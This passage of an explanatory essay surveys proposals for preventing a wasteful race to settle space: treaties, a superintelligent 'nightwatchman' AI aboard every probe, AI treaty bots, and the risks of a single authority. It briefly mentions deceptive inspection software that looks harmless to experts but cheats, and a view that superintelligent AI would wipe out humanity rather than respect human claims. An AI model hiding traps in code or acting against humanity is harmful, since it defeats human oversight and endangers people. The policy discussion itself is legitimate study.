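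*How to Make the Future Better* adds smaller steps. A new law or treaty could include a clause that makes any claim outside the solar system conditional on international agreement. Countries could also sign "if... then" agreements, which would take effect only when, for example, the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's. These measures might meet little resistance today because few officials expect space settlement soon. Forethought thinks settlement may happen only a few years after decision-makers start to take it seriously.

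The nightwatchman proposal deals with enforcement after launch. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, with a narrow set of rules to enforce. It would work as follows:

- The nightwatchman stays more powerful than the colony that the probe founds. It monitors large industrial sites and any new AI systems that could challenge it.
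- It stops further probes from leaving unless they carry a copy of it and obey rules against wasteful racing.
- It prevents colonists from seizing other people's resources, creating suffering on a vast scale or building anything that could destroy the universe.
- If two parties in different star systems ask it to, it checks that both keep their contract.
- It accepts changes to its rules from a legitimate authority, such as a vote of all the colonies.

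This avoids the problem of distance because each nightwatchman prevents breaches on the spot, so nobody has to punish them from another galaxy. Forethought would accept a delay in the first launches to get the design right, and even a thousand-year delay would lose only a tiny share of the reachable galaxies. But the scheme fails if even one group launches a self-copying probe without a nightwatchman, so it can work only if somebody already controls all launches from the solar system.

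### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Farming may have spread this way. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but they could feed more people from the same land, so they tended to win conflicts over it. Assadi describes three conditions that could prevent such a future, and finds it hard to see what else could.

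**A world government** could ban racing. No state has ever ruled the whole world, but Assadi points out that faster growth in one country could change this. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to 15%, and a similar jump might take a country from 15% to 95%. A world government would be most useful before the first launches. Afterwards, its orders would take years or even millions of years to reach the colonists, so it would have to send enforcers with them.

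**Strong multilateral coordination** means several powers jointly restrain themselves without a common ruler, as countries did when they limited the gases that damage the ozone layer. Forethought suggests that the United States could pledge to cap the new power generation it builds each year, and that China could do the same in response. Each could see within months whether the other was complying. Colonies a thousand light-years apart could not check on each other that quickly, so the powers would have to settle the shares and build them into the probes before launch.

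**A strong defensive advantage** would let groups ignore their competitors because nobody could conquer them. Some remote islanders kept their way of life for this reason until ships could reach them. In space, this advantage would protect resources that somebody already owns, but it would not stop a race for unclaimed ones. It could intensify that race, since whoever arrived first could expect to keep what they found. Groups would therefore still need an agreement on shares, which strong defences would help to preserve.

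Assadi also shows how to turn these conditions into a minimum probability. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 60% chance that no world government will form, a 50% chance that strong coordination will then fail too, and a 20% chance that defence will then have no strong advantage. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are absent, its probability is at least 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 6%. In the race to claim empty galaxies, defence does not help, so the last factor drops out and the minimum rises to 30%.

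### Whether AI agents would bargain better than people

A war or a wasteful race leaves less to share than a peaceful deal would, so rational rivals should normally find terms that both prefer. Assadi discusses two obstacles that can stop them. The rivals may have private information about their own strength, and they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal. To see the commitment problem, suppose two countries agree that the first has a 60% chance of winning a war, so they give it 60% of the disputed territory. The extra territory makes it stronger, and nothing stops it from demanding more the next year.

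AI agents might overcome both obstacles. They could show each other their code to prove that they will keep a promise, or use cryptography to reveal their strength without giving away military secrets. Rivals might jointly build "treaty bots", robots designed to enforce an agreement even if either side later changes its mind. An AI agent's exact copies could still keep to a treaty after a billion years, whereas a human leader's successors may reject it. The earlier experiments offer some support, since even models that were selfish without enforced contracts cooperated much more with them.

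Assadi is not fully convinced. If advanced AI systems resemble today's in learning from data, they may find their own inner workings almost as hard to read as we find our brains. Jointly built machines can also contain hidden traps. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write nuclear inspection software that cheated but looked harmless to expert readers. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it still had.

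AI agents also might not be parties to the agreement. They have no seat in the UN talks. Forethought expects the law to start giving AI systems some rights soon, perhaps including the right to make contracts, as corporations can. Until they can make contracts, their owners would have to make any binding agreement for them.

Wei Dai argues that even if AI agents bargained perfectly, reckless agents would have a large advantage over cautious or altruistic ones, because only the reckless can credibly threaten to burn everything or to risk doing so. Dai argues that this problem would remain even if both sides reached a deal and nobody carried out the threat.

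In Dai's contest for a second galaxy, players A and B each end up with 0.75 of a galaxy if they race and 1 if they share peacefully. Suppose A can commit to a war that would leave A with 0.75 and B with only 0.25. A deal would save one galaxy compared with this war. If they split that gain equally, A gets 1.25 and B gets 0.75. They burn nothing, but B is no better off than after an ordinary race.

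This also gives each side a reason to invest in destructive power before the talks begin. *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce* (Francois and Polanco, 2026) models why governments fund research that could help their companies fight over resources in space, even though international law makes governments liable for the damage. In the model, a government whose companies are better able to fight can push for a more favourable treaty, even if the treaty bans fighting. The parties could therefore waste a lot on an arms race before reaching an agreement that prevents a race to the stars. Agreeing early would limit this waste by leaving them less time to arm.

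### The risks of a single authority

An authority strong enough to stop every race could also misuse everything it controls. If an unrestrained race would destroy 5% of the future's value, and an authority that could prevent it had a 10% chance of ruining everything, creating the authority would double the expected loss. If the race would destroy half of all value, the same authority would be well worth creating. How much central control is worth risking therefore depends on how much a race would consume, which is disputed.

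Assadi cites the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian state could be unusually stable, because its rulers and subjects would have no outside world to compare it with and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own nightwatchman proposal without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only the narrow set of rules. It also suggests the nightwatchmen could shut themselves down once the expansion of space had cut the galaxies off from one another.

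Another danger is that every nightwatchman could have the same flaw. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of failing completely. If all the colonies use one design, there is a 1% chance that all of them are affected. With 100 independent designs, the chance that at least one fails is 63%, but on average only one colony in a hundred is affected. Using many designs is safer if a failure harms only the colony where it happens, but much more dangerous if a single unguarded colony could trigger vacuum decay and destroy all the others.

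Even an honest authority could lock in an unfair division. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. In its epilogue, people receive tradable claims to space resources, and the rich buy up other people's galaxies. *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* compares this to Russia after the Soviet Union, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few owners gained control within a decade. The post argues that the stakes in space would be higher, because someone with 1,000 galaxies could live about 1,000 times as long as someone with one.

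The same post suggests banning the sale of these claims, as many countries ban the sale of organs. It also suggests allocating only the resources within 1,000 light-years at first and deciding on each more distant shell later. That first region contains less than 0.01% of the Milky Way's stars, so later generations could correct almost any mistake. But everything outside it would stay unowned in the meantime, and somebody would have to stop people from grabbing it.

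All these plans assume that the most powerful AI systems will respect property. *on owning galaxies* calls this a failure of imagination and argues that superintelligent AI is more likely to wipe out humanity than to honour people's claims to galaxies.

Forethought proposes making agreements temporary so that bad early decisions can be corrected, for example by requiring countries to renew the agreements after 20 years. Intelsat, an international project that built the first global satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent ones started after five years and took four more. The interim terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. With space resources, however, a deadline could revive the race, because countries that expected the next division to favour the strongest would spend those 20 years trying to get ahead.
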